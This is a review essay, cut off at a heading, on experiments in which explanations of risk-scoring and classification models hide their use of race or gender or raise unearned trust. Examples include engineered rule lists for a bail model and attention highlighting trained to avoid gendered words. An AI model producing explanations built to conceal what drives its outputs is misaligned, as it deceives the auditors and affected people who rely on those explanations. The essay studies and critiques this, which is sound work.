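Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the flattering explanation instead of the model itself. This ratio is much less certain than the finding behind it, because only one student (9.1%) in the group that saw the model itself said they trusted it. The ratio would have been 4.9 if a second student in that group had said yes, and infinite if none had. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 64.

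Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this the "winner's curse". When a study has little chance of detecting an effect, a result that reaches significance is likely to be an overestimate. With ten people in each group, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the gap is at least 50 points, so a true gap of 40 points could reach significance only in a sample that exaggerated it. Lakkaraju and Bastani didn't use a significance test to decide what to report, but people are also more likely to notice and repeat a small study's result if it is dramatic.

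The difference in percentage points summarizes the result better than the ratio does. It was about 80 points in this sample, and the true difference could be considerably smaller and still be alarming. If 20% of people would accept the model after reading the model itself, and 60% would accept it after reading the flattering explanation, the ratio would be only 3, but the explanation would still have moved the majority from rejecting the model to accepting it.

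### What the design gets right

Showing some students the model itself was the best decision in the study, because the researchers then didn't have to decide for themselves whether people ought to trust it. It also addresses the objection that law students might not mind a model that uses race. If the inferred counts are right, 10 of the 11 who saw the rules did mind.

Lakkaraju and Bastani assigned students at random, so those who saw the flattering explanation had no particular reason to be more trusting to begin with. Groups of ten can still differ by chance. All five African American students could have landed in the same group, for example, and Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report who was in each. But the p-values already account for such chance differences.

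The explanations' fidelities also differed by at most 1.6 points, so Lakkaraju and Bastani argue that the differences in trust must come from the structure of the explanations. The order of the results supports them, because it is the opposite of what we would expect if students had relied on the fidelity figure. The full explanation had the highest fidelity of the three and the least trust, while the bare explanation had the lowest fidelity and 70% of students still said yes.

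The two sets of rules differ in "structure" beyond the four features, though, because the search produced each set separately. The model's rules start from race and don't use the current charge, while the flattering explanation starts from the current charge and has eight inner rules to the model's six. It looks more like the way a lawyer would think about a case, which may account for some of the extra trust. A cleaner experiment would use pairs of rule lists that differ only in the lines about race and gender. It would also use several such pairs, because a single example of each kind may have its own quirks.

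### Law students and judges

Law students may not be a good substitute for judges in experiments, though they are easier to recruit. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same simulated case to 31 American federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools, varying which law applied and how sympathetic a party was. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, and the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. The two groups also looked at the documents in different patterns and wrote different kinds of reasons.

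Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, review this kind of research and conclude that only fairly realistic experiments, in particular those with real judges, plausibly carry over to real courts. They are mainly concerned with legal tasks, and deciding whether to deploy a model isn't really one, so the bail result may depend less on legal experience than a ruling would. But Spamann and Klöhn's student results suggest one reason judges might respond differently from the students in the bail study. If students follow formal rules more closely than judges do, they may also react more strongly to a feature the rules forbid.

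Judges may not read an explanation as a description of the model. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting state judges to think aloud as they decided cases about invented defendants. Each case came with a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool used in the judges' own courts. After a judge had decided, the researchers added a note on how small changes to the defendant's record would have changed the recommendation. At first, the judges thought the record had really changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant.

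A judge also may not be the right person to ask about deployment. Where courts use the Public Safety Assessment, local groups such as the court, prosecutors and public defenders decide together what to recommend for each combination of risk scores, according to Yacoby and colleagues. A committee might be harder to mislead than one student alone with a web page, since only one member needs to ask whether anyone has checked the results by race.

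The bail model also differs from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the defendant's age, the pending charge and seven measures of past contact with the criminal justice system. The assessment doesn't use race or gender, so any racial bias in it has to come through the other features. The students in the bail study never judged a model of that kind.

### One question about one model

The study measured only stated trust, with a single yes-or-no answer, so we don't know whether the students who said yes would have followed the model's recommendations. Someone might be willing to deploy a model but still override it whenever a case looked odd.

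The study also had no group that saw no explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that the misleading explanations increased trust, but they compared them only with showing the model's own rules. Outside an experiment, people usually can't see those rules, and their alternative to a flattering explanation may be no explanation. If 80% of law students would agree to deploy a bail model knowing only that it was state of the art, then the flattering explanation would hardly have raised trust, and the problem would be that it failed to lower it. If only 20% would agree, the explanation would have raised trust a great deal.

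No one in the study judged a model that really did ignore race and gender, so we can't tell whether the students would have trusted such a model more than the biased one they saw, or whether they could have told the two apart.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also engineered every explanation in the study and didn't test what MUSE would have produced on its own. The study shows how a company that wanted to hide a model's use of race might succeed, but not how often an honest attempt to explain the model would hide it by accident.

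The model counts as untrustworthy because nearly all the students who saw it refused it. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how often it was wrong about African American defendants compared with others, how many more of them it would have kept in jail, or how accurate a model without race and gender would have been. Its rules make it plausible that the model would do harm, but the experiment measured only whether an explanation changed people's verdict, not whether those who read the rules were right to refuse the model because it used race and gender.

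## Why do people judge a model by the features it uses, and are they right to?

Most of the law students' answers fit a simple rule of rejecting a model if it uses race or gender and accepting it otherwise. Anyone with a list of the model's features can apply this rule quickly, without statistics or data about what happened to the defendants. The students named the features they objected to, but their votes don't show why they objected or whether other people would agree.

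### Which inputs people accept

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica investigated. 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the census on gender, education and politics. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, use a computer program to help decide who can be released on bail. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire.

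The table shows how many of the Mechanical Turk workers gave a rating of 5 or more. The panel members ranked the ten in a similar order but agreed less with one another than the workers did.

| Information about the defendant | Rated fair to use |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
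| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of the neighborhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behavior at school | 21% |

More than half of the workers rated the last five features unfair. None of the ten is race or gender, so people object to many inputs that discrimination law doesn't restrict.

To find out why, the researchers listed eight properties that might matter and asked people to rate every feature on each, again from 1 to 7. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of calling a feature fair change when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same.

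| Property of the feature | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause someone to breach bail | 1.29 |
| It can be assessed reliably | 1.27 |
| People can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |
| Using it can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| It is private | 0.95 |
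| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

Relevance matters most by far. If someone is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, rating it one point higher on relevance raises the chance of "fair" to 71%, while rating it one point higher on choice raises it to 54%.

A model of this kind correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' judgments and 87% of the panel's from the eight ratings alone. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for about 57% of the workers' judgments, counting neutral answers as fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties in much the same way, because one formula worked for most of them, and that they disagree mainly about which features have those properties. They disagreed most about causes, such as whether a feature leads people to breach bail.

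The 88% may slightly overstate the support for the theory, because the same people gave both sets of ratings in one sitting. Someone who dislikes a question about school grades may call it irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed the overall spread of the property ratings, but individuals could still have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

The two properties that concern discrimination made no detectable difference. People who thought that a feature resulted from membership of a protected group, or that using it would harm such a group, were about as likely to call it fair as people who didn't, if their other ratings were the same. On this evidence, people will call a proxy feature fair as long as it seems relevant to them.

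### Race, gender and the cost of ignoring them

People disagree much less about race itself, which nearly everyone rejects. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 Americans with college degrees which features a model should use to predict reoffending. Criminal history got 91.5% support, age 35.5%, sex 17.5% and race 6.0%.

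Some people accept a feature they would otherwise consider unfair if it makes predictions more accurate. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) cites an earlier survey of 100 people, 21% of whom thought it fair to use race to predict pretrial risk. The share rose to 42% when the same people were asked to suppose that race made the predictions more accurate. For gender, it rose from 26% to 55%.

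Nyarko and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,009 people who matched the American population in sex, age and ethnicity. Each person chose between two tools for assessing defendants before trial. For half of the participants, one tool used race and the other was blind to it. For the other half, the tools differed in the same way on gender. Among those given no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 65% the gender-blind one.

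Other participants first read a short passage about a drawback of blind tools. The race version said that some experts argue police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go. Three earlier arrests would then be weaker evidence of danger for a Black man than for a white man, and a race-blind tool that treats the two records alike would overestimate the Black man's risk. The researchers scored answers from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other tool). Participants who read the passage averaged close to zero for both race and gender. The passage had a similar effect on 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

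The scale had no neutral point, so an average of zero must mean that people were divided, not indifferent. Each group had only about 60 members of the public. The passage gave one side of the argument, credited it to experts and ended by calling the blind tool discriminatory, so some readers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people treat blindness as a means to better outcomes for disadvantaged groups. Some participants saw invented results instead of the passage. In these results, the blind tool released half of each group, and the race-aware tool released from 30% to 70% of Black defendants. Support for the race-aware tool rose with the share of Black defendants it released. When it released fewer than the blind tool, people answered almost exactly like those who had no information, which suggests that most people assume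 a model will use race against Black defendants.

Participants' explanations fit a different account. Many who preferred the race-aware tool after reading the passage wrote that it would predict better, and almost none mentioned that it would release more Black defendants. The passage may have persuaded them that race was relevant, and relevance was the property that mattered most in the COMPAS survey. Both accounts could be true, since the invented results changed people's answers without mentioning accuracy.

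In a more recent experiment, people's judgments changed much less. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, described a hiring or bail algorithm to 1,193 Americans. The algorithm either treated everyone equally regardless of group, or favored historically marginalized or historically privileged people over others with similar records. People rated equal treatment above both kinds of favoritism. For bail, they rated favoring the marginalized as badly as favoring the privileged, although participants who were not White rated favoring the marginalized higher than White participants did. Telling people beforehand about past and present discrimination had no significant effect.

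The two experiments may have produced different results because they described the use of race differently. Nyarko and colleagues' passage explained how people with equal records can have unequal risks, so using race would correct an error. In Lima and colleagues' version, the records were similar and the algorithm favored one group. People may accept the use of race when it corrects an error but not when it only favors a group, though researchers would have to test both descriptions in one experiment to know.

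People can also judge a model by its outcomes if they can see them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave a fairness assessment tool to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, and most of them correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, had 30 people without AI expertise assess a credit model with a tool that displayed its results by group. Four of them judged the model by which features it ought to use, and three others judged it partly by which features it ought to leave out. The rest looked at outcomes, as the task had asked them to. The law students in the bail study may have relied on features partly because they had no figures on outcomes.

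Most of this evidence comes from the United States. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 were conducted only in the United States and just a few outside Western democracies. Eleven of the 39 were about criminal justice.

### Leaving race out doesn't make a model fair

The rule of thumb can pass a model that ought to fail. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call the formal version of the rule anti-classification. A model satisfies it if any two people who differ only in protected features, such as race or gender, get the same decision.

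A decision procedure can meet that condition and still discriminate. Until the 1960s, American officials used literacy tests that never mentioned race to keep African Americans from voting. In 1955, the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the requirement was illegal because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well.

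A model that doesn't use demographic features can still produce biased results through proxy features. Facebook's Lookalike tool let advertisers submit a list of people and find other users who resembled them. After complaints about discrimination, the company offered a version that didn't use demographic features. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tested both tools with lists skewed by gender, age, race or politics, and both produced audiences with the same kinds of skew.

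Banning the proxies as well is hard, because nearly every feature in common use is at least slightly correlated with race or gender. Removing a protected feature can even create a proxy. Suppose a company's managers have always rated men ten points higher than equally good women, and height has no effect on the ratings. A model trained on these ratings without a gender column will reward height, because men are taller on average. With a gender column, it can assign the ten points to gender and nothing to height. In a method called "train then mask," which Yale Daily News (2021) described, developers include gender during training, then enter the same gender for everyone when they use the model, so the ten points make no difference between applicants. Someone who saw "gender" in a list of this model's features would probably reject it, even though it satisfies anti-classification and, unlike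 the model without the column, doesn't penalize women.

### Using gender can correct an error

People who follow this rule can also reject a model that is better for the group the rule is meant to protect. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores gender tends to overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, for defendants in Broward County. Among defendants with a score of 7, more than 60% of the men but fewer than 50% of the women reoffended. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

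If a court detained everyone who scored 7 or higher, it would jail those women and release men who were just as likely to reoffend. A tool that accounted for gender could detain fewer people, especially women, while preventing just as much crime. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for this reason.

The size of the correction depends on arrest records, which Corbett-Davies and Goel warn can overstate the risk from groups that the police arrest more readily. If the police are more lenient with women, some of the gap in Broward County may come from that leniency. The correction also gives men higher scores than women with the same history. Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin, objected to this, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that using gender to improve accuracy did not violate his right to due process. The court did not decide whether the practice violates the constitutional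 guarantee of equal protection.

By the argument about arrests, race could in theory play a similar role, but Nyarko and colleagues claim only that race-blind tools can overstate Black defendants' risk in some circumstances. The law students' model didn't look like a correction for this, because its rules for African American defendants ignored criminal records.

### Why the rule may be right anyway

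Many people believe that using race is wrong in itself, whatever the outcomes. Nyarko and colleagues asked participants to choose between two reasons for a blind tool. Among those who had received no other information, about three-quarters chose the principle that we should treat people as individuals, and about a quarter chose the risk of worse outcomes for the disadvantaged group.

The principle needs refining, because every statistical model scores people by what similar people have done. A defendant with two earlier arrests gets a score based on other defendants with two earlier arrests. The objection to using race must rest on more specific reasons, perhaps that nobody chooses their race and that governments have long used it to harm people. Those reasons would still apply if a model that used race were slightly more accurate.

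Under American law, whether a government decision is legal depends largely on the features it uses. A policy that classifies people by race must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, while one that classifies by gender faces a somewhat easier test. When Nyarko and colleagues wrote, affirmative action in university admissions was the main example of a racial classification that could pass, but the Supreme Court has since banned it. European Union law on direct discrimination also depends on the grounds for a decision, although Lima and colleagues think it leaves more room than American law for measures that help disadvantaged groups.

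There is also a practical argument for excluding race. If officials may use it whenever they claim that it helps, some will use it to discriminate. Nyarko and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that excluding race could remain the default, with strong evidence required for any exception. Policymakers could build the model with and without race and use the version with race only if it left the protected group better off, though it is unclear whether American courts would allow that.

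The rule therefore seems reasonable as a default. Anyone who uses race in a model should have to justify it, and if a model doesn't use race, its results should still be reported by group. The students who refused the bail model after reading its rules saw no such justification, so they had good reason to refuse.

### The right test on the wrong rules

The students who read the flattering explanation may have applied the same standard just as carefully, but the explanation showed them features that the model didn't use.

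The zip code rule from the lending example satisfies anti-classification, since two applicants from the same part of town get the same answer whatever their group. But the lender's model violates it for every applicant, because changing only an applicant's group always reverses the decision. To discover this, someone would have to run the model on pairs of applicants who differ only in group, rather than read the zip code rule more closely.

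People who care only about outcomes could check the model without an explanation, by counting its decisions for each group. But those who object to the use of race in itself need to know which features the model uses. If they can't inspect or query the model, they have to rely on an explanation, and its fidelity score doesn't measure whether it shows the features the model uses.

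## Have other studies found that explanations can hide bias or create unearned trust?

The bail study was one experiment with one model and 41 students. The most similar experiments used different models, kinds of explanation and questions, so none is a strict replication. Some test whether an explanation can hide a model's use of a prohibited feature, while others test the broader worry that people will trust a model more because it came with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains.

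### Highlighting that avoids gendered words

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict from a short biography whether a person was a physician or a surgeon. More than 80% of the surgeons in their data were men. To make gender a stronger clue, they kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and one in ten of the male physicians. If 80 of every 100 surgeons are men, removing 18 of the 20 women makes the group 98% male.

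The models did use gender. One kind of model was right 96.4% of the time when the biographies included words like "Ms." and "he", but only 93.3% when the researchers trained it on biographies without gendered pronouns.

Three graduate students who didn't know about the research then looked at predictions with some words highlighted, supposedly the ones that mattered most to the model. For each of 50 predictions, they said whether they thought gender had influenced it. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. They did this for three kinds of highlighting.

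| Highlighting | Predictions marked as influenced by gender | Average rating of the highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Avoids gendered words but keeps others, such as "medicine" | 0% | 2.67 |
| Falls mostly on one uninformative word | 0% | 1.00 |

Each kind came from a separate model, but all three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender to get there.

The drop from 66% to zero is as striking as any result in the bail study. The students also agreed closely, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, which suggests they all simply checked whether the highlighting fell on a gendered word. The law students seem to have read their rule lists in much the same way.

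However, all three students gave the lowest possible rating to the kind of highlighting that picked out one uninformative word, so hiding gender was not enough to make the highlighting convincing. Lakkaraju and Bastani theorized that people also want to see the features they expect, and this result fits their theory better than their own bail results did.

With only three raters, small differences between the averages are weak evidence. An average of 3.00 is nine points in total and 2.67 is eight, so one student rating the altered highlighting one point lower would account for the whole gap. The students rated the highlighting rather than the model, and Pruthi and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone would use these models to sort real job applications.

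The wording of the other question also matters, because a student who answered "no" was choosing the statement "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction." After seeing 50 predictions without one highlighted pronoun, a student may well have had no such reason. The titles and pronouns were still in the text, and a student who kept a tally would probably have noticed that the model classified nearly all the women as physicians, but students weren't asked to keep one.

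Pruthi and colleagues showed that the models used gender overall, but they don't report how many of these predictions would have changed if the person's gender had, so the 66% could be too high or too low. The zeros are too low if gender decided even one case in each set, which seems very likely.

### A bar-exam model that fails only Black men

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict whether candidates would pass the American bar exam. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Participants saw race and gender for every case, but none of them worked out that the model used nothing else.

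Because 94.8% of the candidates in the data passed, predicting a pass every time would be more accurate than the model, which is right 93.7% of the time. The model differs from that strategy only in predicting that Black men fail. It gains a correct answer for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed. If both figures cover all of the roughly 20,000 candidates, the difference of 1.1 percentage points means that about 220 more Black men passed than failed, so the model is wrong about most of the Black men in the data.

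Correll and colleagues wanted to know whether true but unhelpful information would make people trust such a model. They borrowed the term "trust junk" for material that raises trust without having any meaningful connection to the model. After they removed people who failed an attention check, 83 online participants remained, in three groups:

- 28 people saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model.
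- 27 people also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of that, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

Each participant saw the model's prediction for eight candidates, judged whether each candidate would pass, and then answered questions about the model. No participant saw how much each feature affected the model's predictions or how those predictions differed by race.

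| | Group that saw everything | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (the other two groups) |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% (the other two groups) |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 (the group that saw least) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (the other two groups) |

All four differences are statistically significant. The gap in agreement is about one candidate out of eight. The group that saw the accuracy statistics but not the charts had a trust score of 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups' scores.

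The results for fairness are weaker. Participants rated how fair the model was across races from 1 to 7, and the average was significantly lower in the group that saw the least information (3.9) than in the other two groups (4.8 in each; p = 0.035). Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics were also slightly better with more information, but not significantly. Even if the extra information had no effect, four independent questions would have a 19% chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the extra information raised trust and agreement, but only suggestive evidence that it made the model seem fairer across races.

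Participants' written comments were consistent with their ratings. In the group that saw the least, 12 of the 28 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and eight said that important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were less common in the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants came close to identifying what drove the predictions, and one person praised the model for having no racial or gender bias.

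The last batch of material may have made the difference because the charts impressed people, or because the profiles of similar candidates directly affected participants' guesses. Those profiles showed the candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions. Most candidates pass, so a participant who saw that similar people had passed might also predict a pass, and would then agree with the model about anyone who wasn't a Black man. That would raise agreement even if participants didn't trust the model, but it wouldn't explain the higher trust score as easily.

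The same profiles also make it unclear what the experiment tested. They added bulk, but they also helped conceal the bias, because showing real results hid the fact that the model would have failed every Black man. An experiment that added each component separately could distinguish the two effects.

Unlike the bail study, this experiment had no group that saw the model's actual rule, so it shows only that people trusted a very bad model more after seeing more about it. Probably few of them would have accepted the rule if they had read it.

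### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation may persuade people even if it contains no real information. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who approached 120 people at a library copy machine and asked to go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies," which added nothing to the request. Researchers call this kind of explanation placebic.

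Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm."

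None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of ten in each of the two groups with explanations. The median answer to most questions about trust was 4 out of 5 with either kind of explanation and 3 without. Eiband and colleagues didn't run statistical tests on these results because the groups were so small. For the salad choice, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.09 when comparing the group without explanations to either of the other groups, and about 0.03 when comparing it to both combined.

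However, the placebo explanations contained some information. One message told users that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm." The reason is vacuous, but the message also claims that the salad would give the best result, and the group without explanations never saw that claim. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may just have believed the message.

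In a larger experiment, people who got placebic explanations were as satisfied with them as people who got useful ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 Americans practice choosing the best age to claim a Social Security pension. A third got no explanations, a third got placebic ones, and a third got explanations of why an answer was best. On a later test without help, those who had seen the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen the placebic ones, who did no better than those who had seen none.

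Other results count against the placebo effect, at least for machines. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Bingjie Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought the explanation came from a human but not when they thought it came from a machine. They also report that, in an experiment by Lee and colleagues on the moderation of online posts, placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Lee and colleagues' is the only one of these placebo experiments that measured perceived bias, so its null result for AI deserves at least as much weight as the result of the experiment with four salads. However, Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

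An explanation that looks wrong can harm a model's reputation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier that explained each answer. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. Pruthi's students reacted similarly to the highlighting that picked out one uninformative word. People seem to accept an explanation that contains no information more readily than one that looks odd.

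Longer explanations don't always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns software agents that choose actions based on their beliefs, goals and plans. People who read full explanations trusted the system less than people who read none, even though the system deserved their trust. Shorter explanations, which covered only why the agent took one action instead of another, led to more trust than the full ones. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or too complicated. In the bar-exam study, the longest display led to the most trust, so length alone can't explain either result.

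### Plausible reasons for random predictions

Two experiments with nearly the same design got opposite results. In both, people gave their own answer, saw a prediction from an AI that was right only half the time, and then decided whether to switch. Some also saw a plausible explanation that was unrelated to how the AI produced its predictions.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 participants read the lyrics of ten old songs from the Eurovision Song Contest, listened to short clips, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations, each built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

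When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer an average of 8% of the time, whether or not they saw explanations. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. Those who saw explanations were also more doubtful that the AI could predict the next winner.

On a questionnaire, though, the same group reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people filled it in, and none of the differences between groups was significant.

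Participants' comments suggest that they had not seen through the explanations. Most of those who commented found them at least somewhat plausible. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and no one pointed out that the AI had no information about it beyond the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. People mostly just preferred their own opinion of the song.

In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) chose tasks on which few people have an opinion. Their 162 participants predicted, for example, whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a location in Australia, and whether water with certain chemical readings was safe to drink. The system's predictions were random, and the researchers picked cases so that half of the predictions were wrong.

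This time, when the system disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds that they would switch were 2.18 times as high if they saw an explanation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers, and their odds of giving a higher rating on "I trust the system" were 2.68 times as high.

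Sadeghi and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagree partly because some tasks are much easier to check than others. People need the explanation only when they can't judge the answer for themselves, and then they have nothing else to go on. That would account for the different results on the song and water tasks. It would also make the bail result less surprising, since a student can't tell whether a bail model is any good by looking at a few of its predictions.

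One of their results fits this account less well. They expected explanations to have a bigger effect on participants who were unsure of their first answer, but found no significant evidence of this. Unsure people switched answers far more often than confident people, with or without an explanation. In the statistical model fitted to the data, unsure people had about an 87% chance of switching with an explanation and 71% without, compared with 14% and 10% for confident people. The study may have been too small to detect a difference between the effect of explanations on unsure people and their effect on confident people.

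The explanations also differed in quality. Spillner and colleagues built theirs on a random line from a song, while Sadeghi and colleagues used real records. Participants in the second study read, for example, that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. The researchers chose the comparison to support whatever the system had predicted, but the figure was true. Participants who changed their answer because of it were responding to evidence, although it had been selected to persuade them.

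### When people's decisions change but their opinions don't

An explanation can also affect people's decisions without affecting what they say about the model. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin altered feature-importance explanations to push people's decisions against a particular group. They compared these with explanations from two standard methods, using four tasks and 913 participants in total. The tasks were predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text. Within each task, everyone received predictions from the same AI model.

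The researchers measured fairness by comparing participants' error rates for each group. In the reoffending task, for example, they compared how often participants wrongly predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives in the biased-text task. The result in the toxic-text task was not statistically significant.

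Three of the eight comparisons (two kinds of error in each of four tasks) were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would rarely produce that many, but the effect didn't appear in every comparison.

Participants did not notice a problem. Those who saw altered explanations rated them about as transparent and useful as other participants rated the standard ones, and reported similar trust in the model. When Li and Yin instead altered explanations to help people, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks, and again ratings did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that people felt the same. But if ratings were a good warning sign, they should have differed between explanations that made decisions less fair and explanations that made them more accurate.

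This is roughly the reverse of the Eurovision result, in which reported trust was slightly higher and behavior stayed the same. A study that measured only reported trust or only behavior could miss the effect, and the bail study measured only what students said.

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos) also found that people had trouble spotting a deceptive explanation. The researchers recruited 200 people online and showed them movie reviews labeled positive or negative, with the words that supported the label highlighted. Sometimes the label was the classifier's real prediction, and sometimes it was the opposite. After removing people who rushed or gave the same answer every time, the researchers had 3,500 answers from 140 people. Participants rated whether the label was correct on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.74 for the classifier's real predictions and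 3.58 for the reversed ones.

The difference is significant (p = 0.008) but small, given that anyone can tell whether a review is positive by reading it. Schneider and colleagues' user study tested whether highlighting could make a false prediction more convincing. It didn't test whether a company could hide its use of gender or race, which is the danger they describe in their introduction. No group saw false labels without highlighting, so we can't tell how much the highlighting contributed. Some participants may have barely read the reviews.

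### Two routes to unearned trust

People can come to trust a biased model in at least two ways, and the evidence for them is different.

In the bail study and in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, the explanation leaves out the feature that would reveal the bias, so readers look for race or gender and don't find it. The effects in both experiments were very large, but the samples were small, so either one would be worth repeating with a few hundred people.

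The extra information in the bar-exam study gave readers accuracy figures, charts and a university's name, none of which indicates whether the model is biased. This way of gaining trust has been tested on more people, but the results conflict. Extra material raised trust in the bar-exam and stroke-risk experiments, had no effect on decisions about Eurovision songs, and lowered trust in the software agents.

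Accurate explanations can also mislead readers without anyone intending it. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked what followed from them. Participants often drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support. For instance, one type of explanation lists the smallest change to an applicant's details that would reverse a decision. Someone could easily assume that the listed features are the most important ones, but the explanation doesn't show that. The formats that people understood best, including feature-importance charts, were also the ones they most often read too much into. People who made these mistakes were more confident than people who recognized what the explanation left out.

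Correll and colleagues relied on this kind of inference. A participant who sees a chart of a candidate's grades will probably assume that the model uses grades, although no one has said so. The law students who read the flattering explanation formed a similar false belief about earlier jail time, but they got it from a rule stated in the explanation. An auditor with access to the bail model could see that the rule doesn't match it, but could check every item in the bar-exam display and find nothing false.

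## Do people notice bias that works through a proxy, and do they correct for it?

A lending model can be biased by gender through a proxy, for example if it gives lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. An accurate chart of the features it used will show the college, and readers have to infer that the college indicates gender. In the bail study, by contrast, the model used race and gender directly, and the explanation left them out.

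Noticing the bias may not be enough to correct for it. For example, a loan officer who thinks a model is unfair to women still has to decide which women to approve. In three experiments, researchers recorded people's decisions on each case, and in two of them they also asked how fair the model seemed.

### A model that uses gender and a model that uses college

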